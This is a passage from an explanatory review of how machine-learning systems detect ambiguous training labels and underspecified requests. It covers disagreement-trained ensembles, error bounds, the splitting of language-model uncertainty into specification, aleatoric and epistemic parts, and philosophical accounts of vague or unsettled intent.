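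error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + critic's discrepancy + a sampling allowance.

With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points.

Suppose the classifier uses the words in HappyFaces images and the critic learns to use the facial expressions. They agree on all the training images and disagree on half of the test images, so the bound on the classifier's error is 50% plus the allowance. The bound holds whether the principal meant expressions, in which case the true error is 50%, or text, in which case it is zero. An ordinary ensemble whose models all use the words would have no disagreement, so its estimated error would be zero.

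The critic must be fairly simple for the bound to be useful. A critic that could tell training images from new ones could agree with the classifier on every training image and disagree on every new one, so the error bound would always be 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's internal features. They reason that the true labels weren't chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If no simple function that fits the training data would imply a high error, it is more likely that the error is low than that the true labels follow a very complicated function.

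Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. For networks whose training did not deliberately make the two kinds of input look alike, the bound held in every case but was off by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version, in which the critic sees only the classifier's final scores for each label, held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points. The confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues was off by only 6.7 points but underestimated the error in 70% of cases. When training made the inputs look alike, the tighter bound held only 75% of the time. They had predicted this weakness, because such training also suppresses the discrepancy.

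The tighter version could fail badly on HappyFaces, although none of the 11 benchmarks contains a case like it. A classifier that reads only the word, and reads it perfectly, gives the same final scores to a smiling face marked SAD and a glum face marked SAD. A critic that takes only those scores as input can't agree with the classifier on the training images and disagree with it on the mixed ones. Its discrepancy would be zero, and the bound would be close to zero even if the principal meant expressions. A real network's scores might retain some trace of the expression, but using the full internal features would be safer.

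### Two interpretations of one pair of models

*Agree to Disagree* uses discrepancy to motivate its search for alternative functions, and Rosenfeld and Garg offer their training loss to replace the one used there. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to fit familiar data and disagree on new data to test whether a distribution shift is harmful. The training is similar in all three papers, but the researchers draw different conclusions from it.

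| Method | Behaviour of the second model on new inputs | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Labels them independently of the first | The labels may have had another meaning |
| ACE | Contradicts the first on a limited share | A second concept also fits the labels |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Contradicts the first as often as it can | The first model's error could be this high |
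| Harmful-shift test | Contradicts the first where it can and is otherwise unsure | The new inputs may reduce accuracy |

A developer who uses DivDis would ask the principal whether to keep the word reader or the expression classifier. A developer who uses the error bound would report that the word reader could be wrong on half of the test images. These conclusions are compatible if the principal has a definite but unstated target, because the word reader would be wrong on those images if the principal meant expressions. If the principal has never considered mixed faces, the 50% is just the share of images that the principal's decision will affect.

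### What can this kind of disagreement prove?

Training models to disagree can reveal that the labels don't determine an answer, even when an ordinary ensemble agrees on one. But it doesn't show that both answers are acceptable.

Suppose you want to tell cats from dogs, and your labelled photographs were all taken indoors and your unlabelled ones outdoors. One head could learn to recognise cats and dogs everywhere, and another could do so indoors but give the opposite answer outdoors. Both fit every label, and they disagree about every outdoor photograph, but nobody uses "cat" in the second sense. As Lee, Yao and Finn point out, DivDis won't produce diverse heads if only one function achieves a low training loss, but a flexible network can usually fit the same labels with many functions, most of them absurd.

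Training for disagreement can be useful even when there is only one sensible target. On Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative that also used unlabelled images. Whether tissue contains a tumour doesn't depend on what the principal meant, so the heads represented competing guesses about a fact.

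The developer also partly chooses how much the models disagree. A larger λ₁ in DivDis or a higher lower bound in ACE produces more disagreement. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) lets training either preserve or suppress disagreement, and finds that the better choice depends on how the human annotators disagree. A 30% disagreement rate from an ensemble tuned this way therefore doesn't mean the same as 30% from an ordinary one.

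The heads can still agree after this training even if there is more than one possible target. The unlabelled images may have contained no conflict, the optimisation may have failed, or there may have been too few heads. Daniels and colleagues used two heads throughout, so at most two of the four candidate rules for HappyFaces (face, word, both, either) could have appeared at once.

### Checking the alternatives

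One safeguard is to check whether the second head makes clearly more mistakes on labelled images held back from training. If it does, those images are evidence against it. A related check in ACE raises the lower bound in steps and tracks the loss on held-back images, both labelled and unlabelled. The loss should stay fairly flat until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because the heads are forced to disagree where the real concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues found that this worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones. Similarly, Rosenfeld and Garg found that how fast a critic learns gives some indication of whether its bound is reliable.

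Labelled images alone can't rule out the reversed outdoor classifier, though, because it makes no mistakes indoors. Its loss on those images is zero, the same as the sensible head's. When two features matched perfectly in training, ACE runs with a lower loss on labelled images even tended to have a higher test error.

A developer can also check whether the alternative follows a rule that someone can describe. For the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, Lee, Yao and Finn highlighted the parts of each image behind a prediction. One head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could choose between them without new labels. A developer could also retrain with other seeds, since an alternative that never reappears is probably an accident of one run.

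The third check is whether a few labels settle many disputed inputs. If one head has learned expressions and the other has learned words, the head that is right about the first mixed face should be right about the rest. If the disagreement is just scattered error, each head will be right about some of the disputed images. If each label were a fair coin flip between the heads, the same head would be right about all of the first five images with a probability of only 1 in 16.

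An even split between the heads is also informative, because it can mean that neither has learned what the principal wants. Suppose the principal wants "happy" only when both the face and the word are happy. The text head is then right about smiling faces marked SAD, and the expression head is right about glum faces marked HAPPY. With equal numbers of each, both heads are right half the time. DivDis would still return one of them, so the developer should check the winning head's score as well as which head won. A principal who hasn't decided how to classify mixed faces could produce the same split.

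An alternative can pass all these checks without being an acceptable reading. Lee, Yao and Finn describe a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. If all of them did, a drain detector would fit the labels perfectly and follow a clear rule, and one X-ray of an untreated patient would be enough to separate it from a detector of collapsed lungs. But a doctor who asked for help with diagnosis would not have meant for the model to detect drains.

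## Can unclear intent and lack of knowledge be measured separately?

The doctor in the chest X-ray example could rule out the drain detector by saying that the model must also find collapsed lungs in untreated patients. An ordinary image classifier can't use that explanation, but a language model can take it as part of its input. Researchers can therefore add different explanations to the same request, leave the model unchanged, and measure how much the answer depends on the explanation.

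### Asking the same question in several ways

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023) replaces the usual ensemble of models with an ensemble of inputs. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players.

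1. A language model generates several clarifications of the question, such as "which team" and "which player". If the question is already clear, the clarifications are empty.
2. A single model answers each clarified question several times. Answers with the same meaning count as one answer.
3. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty, and it divides into two parts:

H(all answers) = average H(answers to one clarified question) + I(answer; clarification).

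The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. Suppose the model always names the Yankees when asked about teams, but is evenly split between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio when asked about players. Overall, its answers are 50% Yankees, 25% Berra and 25% DiMaggio, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average entropy after clarification is 0.5 bits, so clarifying the question removes 1 bit of uncertainty, which is the mutual information. The remaining 0.5 bits come from lack of knowledge about the player.

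Hou and colleagues use the same arithmetic as an ensemble's mutual-information score, with clarifications in place of models, but they reverse the labels. For an ensemble, the mutual information is epistemic and the average entropy is aleatoric. Hou and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguous input, and the average entropy epistemic. Calling the average entropy epistemic is correct only if ambiguous inputs are the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this label departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on the mutual information.

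Walha and colleagues keep these labels but measure the spread of the answers more finely. They calculate a similarity score for each pair of answers, whereas grouping by meaning forces a yes-or-no decision about whether "extremely high" and "somewhat high" are the same answer. They then arrange the scores in a matrix, divide it by the number of answers and take the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit for unrelated answers (s = 0), 0.47 bits for a similarity of 0.8 and 0 for identical answers (s = 1).

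### Separating chance from ignorance

Calling the remainder epistemic is misleading when the outcome is random even for a perfectly clear question. Suppose someone asks whether it will rain in Springfield tomorrow. Half of the people who ask mean a town where the chance of rain is 90%, and half mean one where it is 10%. A perfect forecaster who doesn't know which town is meant should say 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the town is known, 0.47 bits remain because the weather itself is random. Labelling them epistemic would wrongly suggest that a better forecaster could remove them.

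Vashurin and colleagues make this objection and derive a three-part division. Let x be the question as typed, z the fully specified question, and y the outcome. Let p and p_z be the true outcome probabilities given x and given z, respectively, and let q be the model's prediction from x. They assume that x gives no further information about the outcome once z is known, so p is the average of p_z over the possible readings.

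1. Score the prediction by −log₂ q(y), which is large if the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. The expected loss is H(p) + KL(p‖q). The first term is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second, a divergence that is zero only when q = p, is the extra loss caused by the model's errors.
2. A perfect predictor who also knew the reading would have an expected loss equal to the average of H(p_z). This is lower than H(p) by the average of KL(p_z‖p).
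3. Combining the two gives

expected loss = average H(p_z) + average KL(p_z‖p) + KL(p‖q).

The table applies the formula to a model that predicts a 70% chance of rain in Springfield.

| Part | Formula | Springfield | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | average H(p_z) | 0.47 bits | Decline to answer, or accept the risk |
| Specification | average KL(p_z‖p) | 0.53 bits | Ask the user |
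| Epistemic | KL(p‖q) | 0.13 bits | Improve the model |

The same division works for any loss that the true probabilities minimise. If the loss is whether the answer is wrong, specification uncertainty is the expected increase in the chance of a correct answer after clarification. For Springfield, asking which town the user means raises that chance from 50% to 90%, so specification uncertainty is 40 percentage points.

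### Two models and two readings

In practice nobody knows p or p_z, so Vashurin and colleagues estimate the three parts with an ensemble of models and a set of generated readings. Every model answers under every reading.

- The residual aleatoric part is the average entropy of one model's answers under one reading.
- The specification part is the average entropy of each model's answers pooled over the readings, minus the residual part.
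- The epistemic part is the entropy of all the answers pooled, minus the average entropy of each model's pooled answers.

The epistemic part is the usual mutual-information score, calculated after averaging each model's predictions over the readings. The other two parts add up to the usual aleatoric term. The next table shows simple cases with two possible answers, A and B.

| Model 1 (reading 1, reading 2) | Model 2 (reading 1, reading 2) | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
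|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| A, A | B, B | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| coin flip, coin flip | coin flip, coin flip | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | B, A | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

If A is the Yankees and B is Yogi Berra, the first row describes two models that can answer either question correctly once the user specifies which one is meant. In the second row, the models give conflicting answers however the question is put.

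An ordinary ensemble can give the same score in these two cases. Suppose both models know both answers, but the user types the original question without specifying a reading. Model 1 treats it as a question about teams and always answers A, while model 2 treats it as a question about players and always answers B. The usual score is then 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, as in the second row. Supplying the readings shows that the models belong in the first row.

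The HappyFaces classifiers remain in the second row even when someone supplies the readings. A network trained only on labelled pictures can't follow an instruction to read the word instead of the face, so the emotion classifier and the text classifier give the same answers as before. Ambiguity about what the training labels meant therefore stays in the epistemic part. The three-part division can separate out ambiguity in a request only if the models can act on a clearer request.

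The last row shows a weakness in the estimates. The models contradict each other under both readings, so at least one must be wrong each time, but the epistemic part is zero because each model's answers, pooled across the two readings, are half A and half B. Vashurin and colleagues list four ways to estimate the parts. Two would move this bit of uncertainty from specification to residual, but none would count it as epistemic. A developer would ask the user which reading was meant and only then find that the models disagree about the answer. Recalculating the score after each clarification would be safer.

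### Deleting the answer from a passage

The main experiments test whether each part responds to its own kind of problem. CoQAR is a collection of text passages with questions about them. Vashurin and colleagues took 1,000 of these questions and deleted the sentences that contained the evidence for the answers, creating a dataset they call CoQAR-U. A good detector of missing information should score the damaged passages higher than the originals.

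For every passage, GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, produced five clarifications in two steps. It first listed up to four kinds of fact that might be missing, plus a category for anything else, and gave each a probability. After a random draw from this list, it wrote a sentence or two supplying the chosen fact. If it judged that the passage already answered the question, it added nothing. It never saw the deleted sentences or the correct answer.

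A mixed ensemble of four small models from different developers then answered each question ten times under each clarification. The second test used AmbigQA, a set of questions without passages. Of these questions, 1,141 have two or more interpretations and 830 have one. In this test, the clarifications were rewritten questions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen underspecified input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well-specified one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one.

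| Score from the mixed ensemble | Damaged passages | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| With clarifications: specification | 0.787 | 0.602 |
| With clarifications: residual aleatoric | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| With clarifications: epistemic | 0.523 | 0.440 |
| With clarifications: total | 0.659 | 0.525 |
| Without clarifications: disagreement between models | 0.711 | 0.454 |
| Without clarifications: average entropy | 0.771 | 0.507 |
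| Without clarifications: total | 0.780 | 0.500 |

On the damaged passages, disagreement between the models was a fairly good sign of missing information before they received the clarifications (AUROC 0.711), but was close to chance afterward (0.523). This would be expected if each model had been filling the gap in its own way. For two other ensembles, each made of five fine-tuned copies of one model, disagreement without clarifications scored only about 0.60, perhaps because similar copies tend to fill gaps in the same way.

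As a detector, the specification score was barely better than total uncertainty without clarifications (0.787 compared with 0.780), and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Its advantage is that it indicates which action to take, whereas high total uncertainty doesn't show whether to ask the user, improve the model or decline to answer.

The specification score also depends heavily on whether the generator, a separate model, treats a passage as complete. When the generator, GPT-5.6 Luna, added nothing to a passage in all five draws, the models received the same input each time, so the score was close to zero regardless of their knowledge. It would be useful to know how well the generator's judgment alone detects damaged passages.

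The generated clarifications were a poor substitute for the missing text. The mixed ensemble answered 92% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 36% with the damaged ones. Averaging over the five clarifications raised accuracy on the damaged passages only to 47%.

### Missing facts and unclear intentions

The damaged passages are missing a fact, but the meaning of the question is always clear. If the deleted sentence said where a character hid the key, readers still know what "Where is the key?" means. Vashurin and colleagues use "intent" for any fully specified version of the input, so their specification score covers missing facts as well as unclear wishes. In the terms used for HappyFaces, a damaged passage is closer to a case that needs data from elsewhere than to a case of unidentified intent.

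AmbigQA is the better test of unclear intent, but the results on it were much weaker. The specification score reached 0.602 with the mixed ensemble, and 0.658 and 0.668 with the two ensembles of fine-tuned copies. With single models it ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. It was still the best score in every case, and total uncertainty without clarifications was no better than chance.

One possible reason is that the models knew few of the answers. The mixed ensemble answered only 36% of the well-specified questions correctly, so its answers varied a lot even when the question was clear. Rewriting the well-specified questions also raised its accuracy on them to 43%, although they supposedly needed no clarification. The generator may have added helpful facts along with the clarifications, or some questions labeled well-specified may not have been fully clear.

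The results on a different task, detecting wrong answers, cast doubt on the other two labels. On undamaged passages, the residual aleatoric score separated the mixed ensemble's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.673 for the epistemic score. On the well-specified AmbigQA questions, the figures were 0.720 and 0.543. But questions like these normally have a single correct answer, so very little of the uncertainty about them can be due to chance. A model that has never learned who won a race spreads its probability over several names, and if the whole ensemble does this, the formula counts the spread as residual aleatoric, even though more training could reduce it.

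Vashurin and colleagues grant that the older labels are justified when the intent fully determines the outcome, which is roughly true of factual questions. Hou and colleagues therefore had some reason to call the remainder epistemic for these datasets. These experiments separated specification fairly well from chance and ignorance, but did not separate those two well from each other.

The separation was cleaner in a test with sound. Vashurin and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to identify the composer of a piano recording. They then silenced part of each of 100 ten-second excerpts and filled each gap in five ways with an audio generator. The specification score distinguished three seconds of silence from one second with an AUROC of 0.970. The epistemic score detected recordings from an unfamiliar collection best, with an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.804 depending on the length of the gap, while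 the residual score was no better than chance.

The image test used an ensemble of 20 classifiers to distinguish ordinary photographs from the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, again with part of each image hidden. The epistemic and residual scores were almost equally good with the two smaller hidden areas. With the largest, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.640 and the residual score 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

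The specification score's success in the sound and image tests is partly built in, because a larger gap leaves the generator more to invent. These tests also concern missing facts rather than unclear intent, since who composed a piece doesn't depend on what anyone intends.

### Why the split depends on the readings

Questions and answers alone cannot determine how much uncertainty comes from specification. Suppose 1,000 people type the same question, and the correct answer is A for 500 of them and B for the other 500. Perhaps everyone meant the same thing and the outcome was a coin flip, in which case specification uncertainty is zero. Or perhaps half of them meant one thing and half another, and the answer is always A under one reading and always B under the other, in which case specification uncertainty is 1 bit. Both cases produce the same records, so telling them apart requires information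 from another source, as with Young's mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

In the experiments, a generator supplies the clarifications, so its mistakes affect the estimates. Suppose 20% of the people who ask the World Series question mean players, the rest mean teams, and the generator samples clarifications in the same proportions. If each reading has one definite answer, the true specification uncertainty is H(0.2) = 0.72 bits. But there is a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance that five random clarifications will all be about teams, which would make the estimate zero. The generator can also raise the estimate for a clear question by producing a reading nobody has in mind.

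Vashurin and colleagues respond that this dependence is unavoidable, because any method of splitting the uncertainty needs some model of what people might mean. They add that the specification score was the strongest signal of missing information with every generator they tried, including an image generator that used the same fixed prompt for every picture and no language model. This is good evidence that the ranking of inputs doesn't depend on one generator, but it doesn't show that the number of bits is right. The score would also be the same for a user who had never considered the difference.

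### Questions with several correct answers

Clarifying a question can't remove all the ambiguity if the clear question still has several correct answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where several drugs are plausible. By contrast, asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has only one answer, insulin. The paper measures a model's true epistemic uncertainty as KL(p*‖p), the divergence between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's prediction, p.

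When only one answer is correct, the usual scores are provably informative about the model's error, measured as the divergence of its prediction from the true distribution. If a model gives no answer more than 60%, the correct answer gets at most 60%, so the divergence is at least −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. Confident predictions can still be wrong, but not often if the model's average loss is low. Suppose the average loss is 0.4 bits and 80% of the predictions give some answer a probability of at least 95%. When one of these confident predictions is wrong, the correct answer gets at most 5%, a loss of at least 4.3 bits, so no more than 12% of them can be wrong. An ensemble's mutual-information score can't exceed the entropy of its average prediction, so a high score also implies a large error.

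These guarantees no longer hold when several answers are correct. Suppose the task is to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and one model always says Elsa while another always says Anna. The mutual-information score is then 1 bit, its maximum, but the models' average prediction of 50% each is only 0.09 bits away from the distribution that Tomov and colleagues use as the truth, 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. More generally, no score based only on a prediction can show how wrong that prediction is, because an even split between two answers is exactly right if the truth is an even split but off by 1 bit if only one answer is correct.

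To test this, they added answer distributions to two existing question sets, producing MAQA∗ with 468 examples and AmbigQA∗ with 2,553. They estimated each distribution by counting how often each answer appears as a fact in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Distributions from two other large text collections were similar.

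The table shows how well two scores ranked questions by true epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 means random ranking. Semantic entropy is the entropy of one model's answers grouped by meaning, and the ranges cover six models. The mutual-information score came from ensembles of three models. TriviaQA has one correct answer per question.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
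| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Small networks trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from a model's internal activity did little better, with a best score of 0.65 on MAQA∗. On the most ambiguous questions, several uncertainty measures ranked predictions in the wrong direction, with high entropy indicating a good prediction.

Some of this failure comes from the benchmark defining the truth by how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire triangle question is never wrong and would satisfy a user who asked for one component, but its error under this definition is infinite because it gives no probability to fuel or oxygen. A model can also know all the acceptable answers without reproducing Wikipedia's frequencies. This criticism doesn't change the basic point that disagreement between "Elsa" and "Anna" is no evidence of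 ignorance.

### When disagreement between language models is informative

Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning when there is one correct answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares five models of similar size on ten tasks. A model's epistemic score is the average similarity among its own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of all five models. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.55, the score is 0.40.

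The epistemic score was most useful when a model kept repeating the same answer. In the 5% of cases where models were most self-consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher scores than right ones. Used alone, the score wasn't always better than self-consistency, even on TriviaQA. But the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty worked better on all ten tasks for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

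Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic score identified errors better on datasets where the questions that different models answered correctly overlapped more (a correlation of 0.72). It did worse where choosing the best model for each question would bring a larger improvement (−0.72). These correlations are rough because they come from only about ten datasets.

Translation and questions about a given passage were among the tasks where disagreement best indicated errors, because the models tended to give similar answers when they were right and different ones when they were wrong. Summarisation was the worst, since a text can have many good summaries. The researchers conclude that when a question has several distinct correct answers, disagreement "does not necessarily reflect uncertainty". A developer therefore needs to know roughly how many answers are acceptable before treating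 disagreement as a sign that the models lack knowledge.

### One uncertainty under several names

These papers often use different terms for the same uncertainty. The table lists their terms for the uncertainty about a question such as "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?"

| Source | What a clarification would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble score | Epistemic if models adopt different readings, aleatoric if each model is split between them | Not measured separately |
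| Hou and colleagues, Walha and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Specification, a part of aleatoric | Residual aleatoric and epistemic |
| *Position* | Underspecification, neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic | Several kinds |

Part of the reason is that, as Young points out, reducibility depends on what someone can do about the uncertainty. If a chatbot must answer the question exactly as typed, more training won't reveal which reading the user meant, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, the same uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. *Position* cites an argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the two labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. On this view, the label can change during a conversation, depending on whether the chatbot is going to ask another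 question.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is, even when the question is fixed. *Position* describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data. A third definition uses the distance from the training data, which can't be determined from the example. The two perfect HappyFaces classifiers are in the same position, so their uncertainty about a mixed face could correctly be called very high or very low, depending on the definition.

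Sorting uncertainty by what would remove it avoids these disputes, but a developer also needs to know who has the missing information. *Position* distinguishes uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about its context. Users can usually explain what task they had in mind, such as which country they mean when they ask when the first Harry Potter film came out. However, they may not know the missing context. If they have only a damaged copy of a passage, for example, they can't supply the deleted sentence, so a high specification score would prompt a question they can't answer.

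## When is more than one candidate a valid target?

A developer has to decide which candidate rules to include before asking a principal to choose between them. Fitting the training labels is too weak a requirement. A lookup table could store every labelled HappyFaces image with its label and give every other image a fixed answer chosen by a coin flip. It would fit the labels as well as the emotion classifier does. For 20 new images there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such tables, and two picked at random disagree on 10 of the 20 images on average. If all these tables were valid targets, every task would be ambiguous, even telling cats from dogs.

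### Agreement, coherence and acceptance

A stricter requirement is that a candidate agree with everything the principal has said and shown, including the labels, the request, its purpose and any later corrections. Suppose the principal mentioned that she wants to know which guests enjoyed a party. The text classifier fits every label but fails this requirement, because a printed word is no sign that a guest had a good time. The lookup table is harder to exclude this way, because its random answers on the unlabelled images contradict nothing if the principal has said nothing about those images.

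Coherence requires that a person could state the rule behind the answers without listing the inputs one by one. The table does fail this requirement, as would a series of coin flips, while a rule like "happy if the face smiles" meets it. But absurd rules also meet it if they are easy to state. For example, the classifier that recognises cats and dogs indoors and gives the opposite answer outdoors is coherent.

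The developer can exclude that classifier by also requiring the principal to accept a candidate's rule. She accepts a rule if, after someone explains it to her, she agrees that a system following it would do what she asked. The explanation has to include cases where the candidates give different answers. A doctor who hears only that a model "finds signs of a collapsed lung" might accept the drain detector, but not after seeing that it labels an untreated patient with a collapsed lung as healthy. The agreement requirement is still needed, because a principal may accept a rule that contradicts half of her own labels. She then has to withdraw either the labels or her acceptance.

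A principal can accept a rule because she meant it or because it would serve her purpose just as well. More than one candidate can therefore be valid, even when the candidates conflict and she had only one in mind.

### Tanks, sunshine and brightness

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem, which he calls *inductive ambiguity*, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. More than one simple concept fits the data, and the learner needs to find out which one the user intended. His example is an old story, which he calls a fable, about a neural network that supposedly learned to spot camouflaged tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the labels fit "tanks", "sunny weather" and "bright pixels" equally well.

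Brightness is by far the simplest of the three concepts, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it, even though it is an accident of how the photos were taken. Simplicity is therefore a poor test of whether a candidate is a valid target. Yudkowsky would rather have the system detect that several fairly simple concepts fit, even if one is much simpler than the others, and ask the user which one they meant.

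The same accident could have happened in HappyFaces if the photographer had used a flash for every happy picture. The table applies the three requirements to a principal who asked only for "the happy pictures".

| Candidate rule | Agrees with the labels and the request | Coherent | Likely reaction once explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The face smiles | yes | yes | accepts it |
| The word is HAPPY | yes | yes | depends on what the pictures are for |
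| The picture is bright | labels yes, request doubtful | yes | rejects it |
| Lookup table with random answers | yes | no | rejects it |

Brightness is perfectly coherent and fits every label, so the only evidence against it is the meaning of the request and the principal's reaction. Whether the text classifier is a valid target depends on her purpose. If she is testing software that reads signs, she may reject the emotion classifier instead.

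Asking doesn't help if the system has already settled on the wrong concept and only asks about its details. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with every sad training picture below 0.3 and every happy one above 0.7. To find the exact boundary, the system shows the principal a grey square with a brightness of 0.5. She doesn't know why she is being shown it, and answers that it isn't happy. The system tries 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675 and gets the same answer each time. It has narrowed the boundary to a range of 0.025 but learned nothing about smiles. Yudkowsky describes the same failure with a user who keeps rejecting patches of intermediate brightness as "not tanks". A dark photograph of a smiling face marked HAPPY would have exposed the mistake immediately.

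The system will only ask about that photograph if it suspects that something other than brightness matters. Yudkowsky suggests blocking the concept it has already learned and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one, which resembles what DivDis and ACE do. He also suggests generating random examples of the learned concept and looking for differences from the real positive examples. Random bright images would rarely contain a face, so they would be easy to tell apart from the happy training pictures, a sign that the brightness rule misses something those pictures share. But the check would also flag the emotion classifier, because randomly generated smiling faces wouldn't have the word HAPPY printed on them. The check therefore can't determine whether the principal cares about what a rule leaves out.

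Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on the article that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably work out what was going on, for example by predicting how a person would judge two proposed labels for a new image. He therefore sees the problem as one of motivation, not ability to learn. His argument is convincing for brightness, which almost any principal would reject. But for a smiling face marked SAD, there may be no definite judgement to predict.

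### Does the principal always have a target in mind?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explicitly assume that she does. Their aim is to separate catastrophic behaviour by an AI agent from behaviour that is merely worse than ideal. They measure an agent's performance by the expected total reward under the designer's true reward function, which represents her preferences. They then compare it with two reference values. The baseline value is what she gets if she never deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is what she gets from a course of events unrelated to her preferences. For a degree η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

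η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In their toy example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

All of these values are averages over possible reward functions, because at the start the designer doesn't know which one represents her preferences. Marklund and colleagues attribute this entirely to a lack of time and effort, and assume that with enough time she could write her preferences down as a computer program. They call her uncertainty "specification uncertainty", a term that Vashurin and his co-authors use for an intent hidden behind an input. Both uses presuppose a single intent. But Marklund and colleagues accept that the designer may not know how the environment works, however long she thinks.

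One of their examples is a designer who wants to build a city in Minecraft and already has a particular city in mind. Suppose she has never thought about canals, and an agent digs some. The result is worth 10 if she prefers a city with canals and −2 if she doesn't, which averages 4 at even odds. If she has a preference and just hasn't written it down, the true value is either 10 or −2, and 4 is a reasonable forecast. If she has no preference yet, neither figure is the true value, and it is unclear what the even odds refer to.

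Time to think might also create a preference instead of revealing one. A designer who spends a week on the question and then writes down that she wants canals may have discovered that preference or formed it during the week. If she would have reached the same answer after seeing the options in a different order, that would be evidence that she already had the preference.

The opposing view is that the speaker may have no settled intent to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes a 1902 dictionary entry by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that comes close to defining unsettled intent. According to Peirce, a statement is vague if there are possible situations that the speaker never considered and it is intrinsically uncertain whether he would have counted them as included or excluded. The uncertainty exists because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate",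 not because the listener is ignorant of what the speaker meant.

The encyclopedia opens with the example of a man with two heads who loses one. He has been decapitated if "decapitate" means "remove a head", but not if it means "make headless". The two definitions agree about everybody with one head, so people using the word ordinarily have never had to choose between them. Similarly, the labelled HappyFaces images can be classified correctly by either the smile or the written word.

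Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), summarised in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), gives a scientific example. Newtonian physicists spoke of "mass", but relativity distinguishes proper mass, which doesn't depend on an object's speed, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Field argues that there is no fact about which of the two the Newtonians meant, and that their word *partially referred* to both (also called partial denotation). If he is right, even Newton could not have said which one he meant. An object with a proper mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonian measurements fitted both.

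Field's claim covers only certain terms, so it leaves room for tasks with a single target. W. V. Quine argued much more broadly that no fact determines whether a foreign word used around rabbits refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. If that is right, "cat" is as indeterminate as "mass", and distinguishing definite from indefinite targets doesn't help a developer.

### Reasoning without choosing a meaning

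*Supervaluationism* is a theory of how to reason with such words before anyone has made them precise. A statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. The philosophers Kit Fine and David Lewis, who developed the approach, treat a vague word as having many precise meanings that closely resemble each other.

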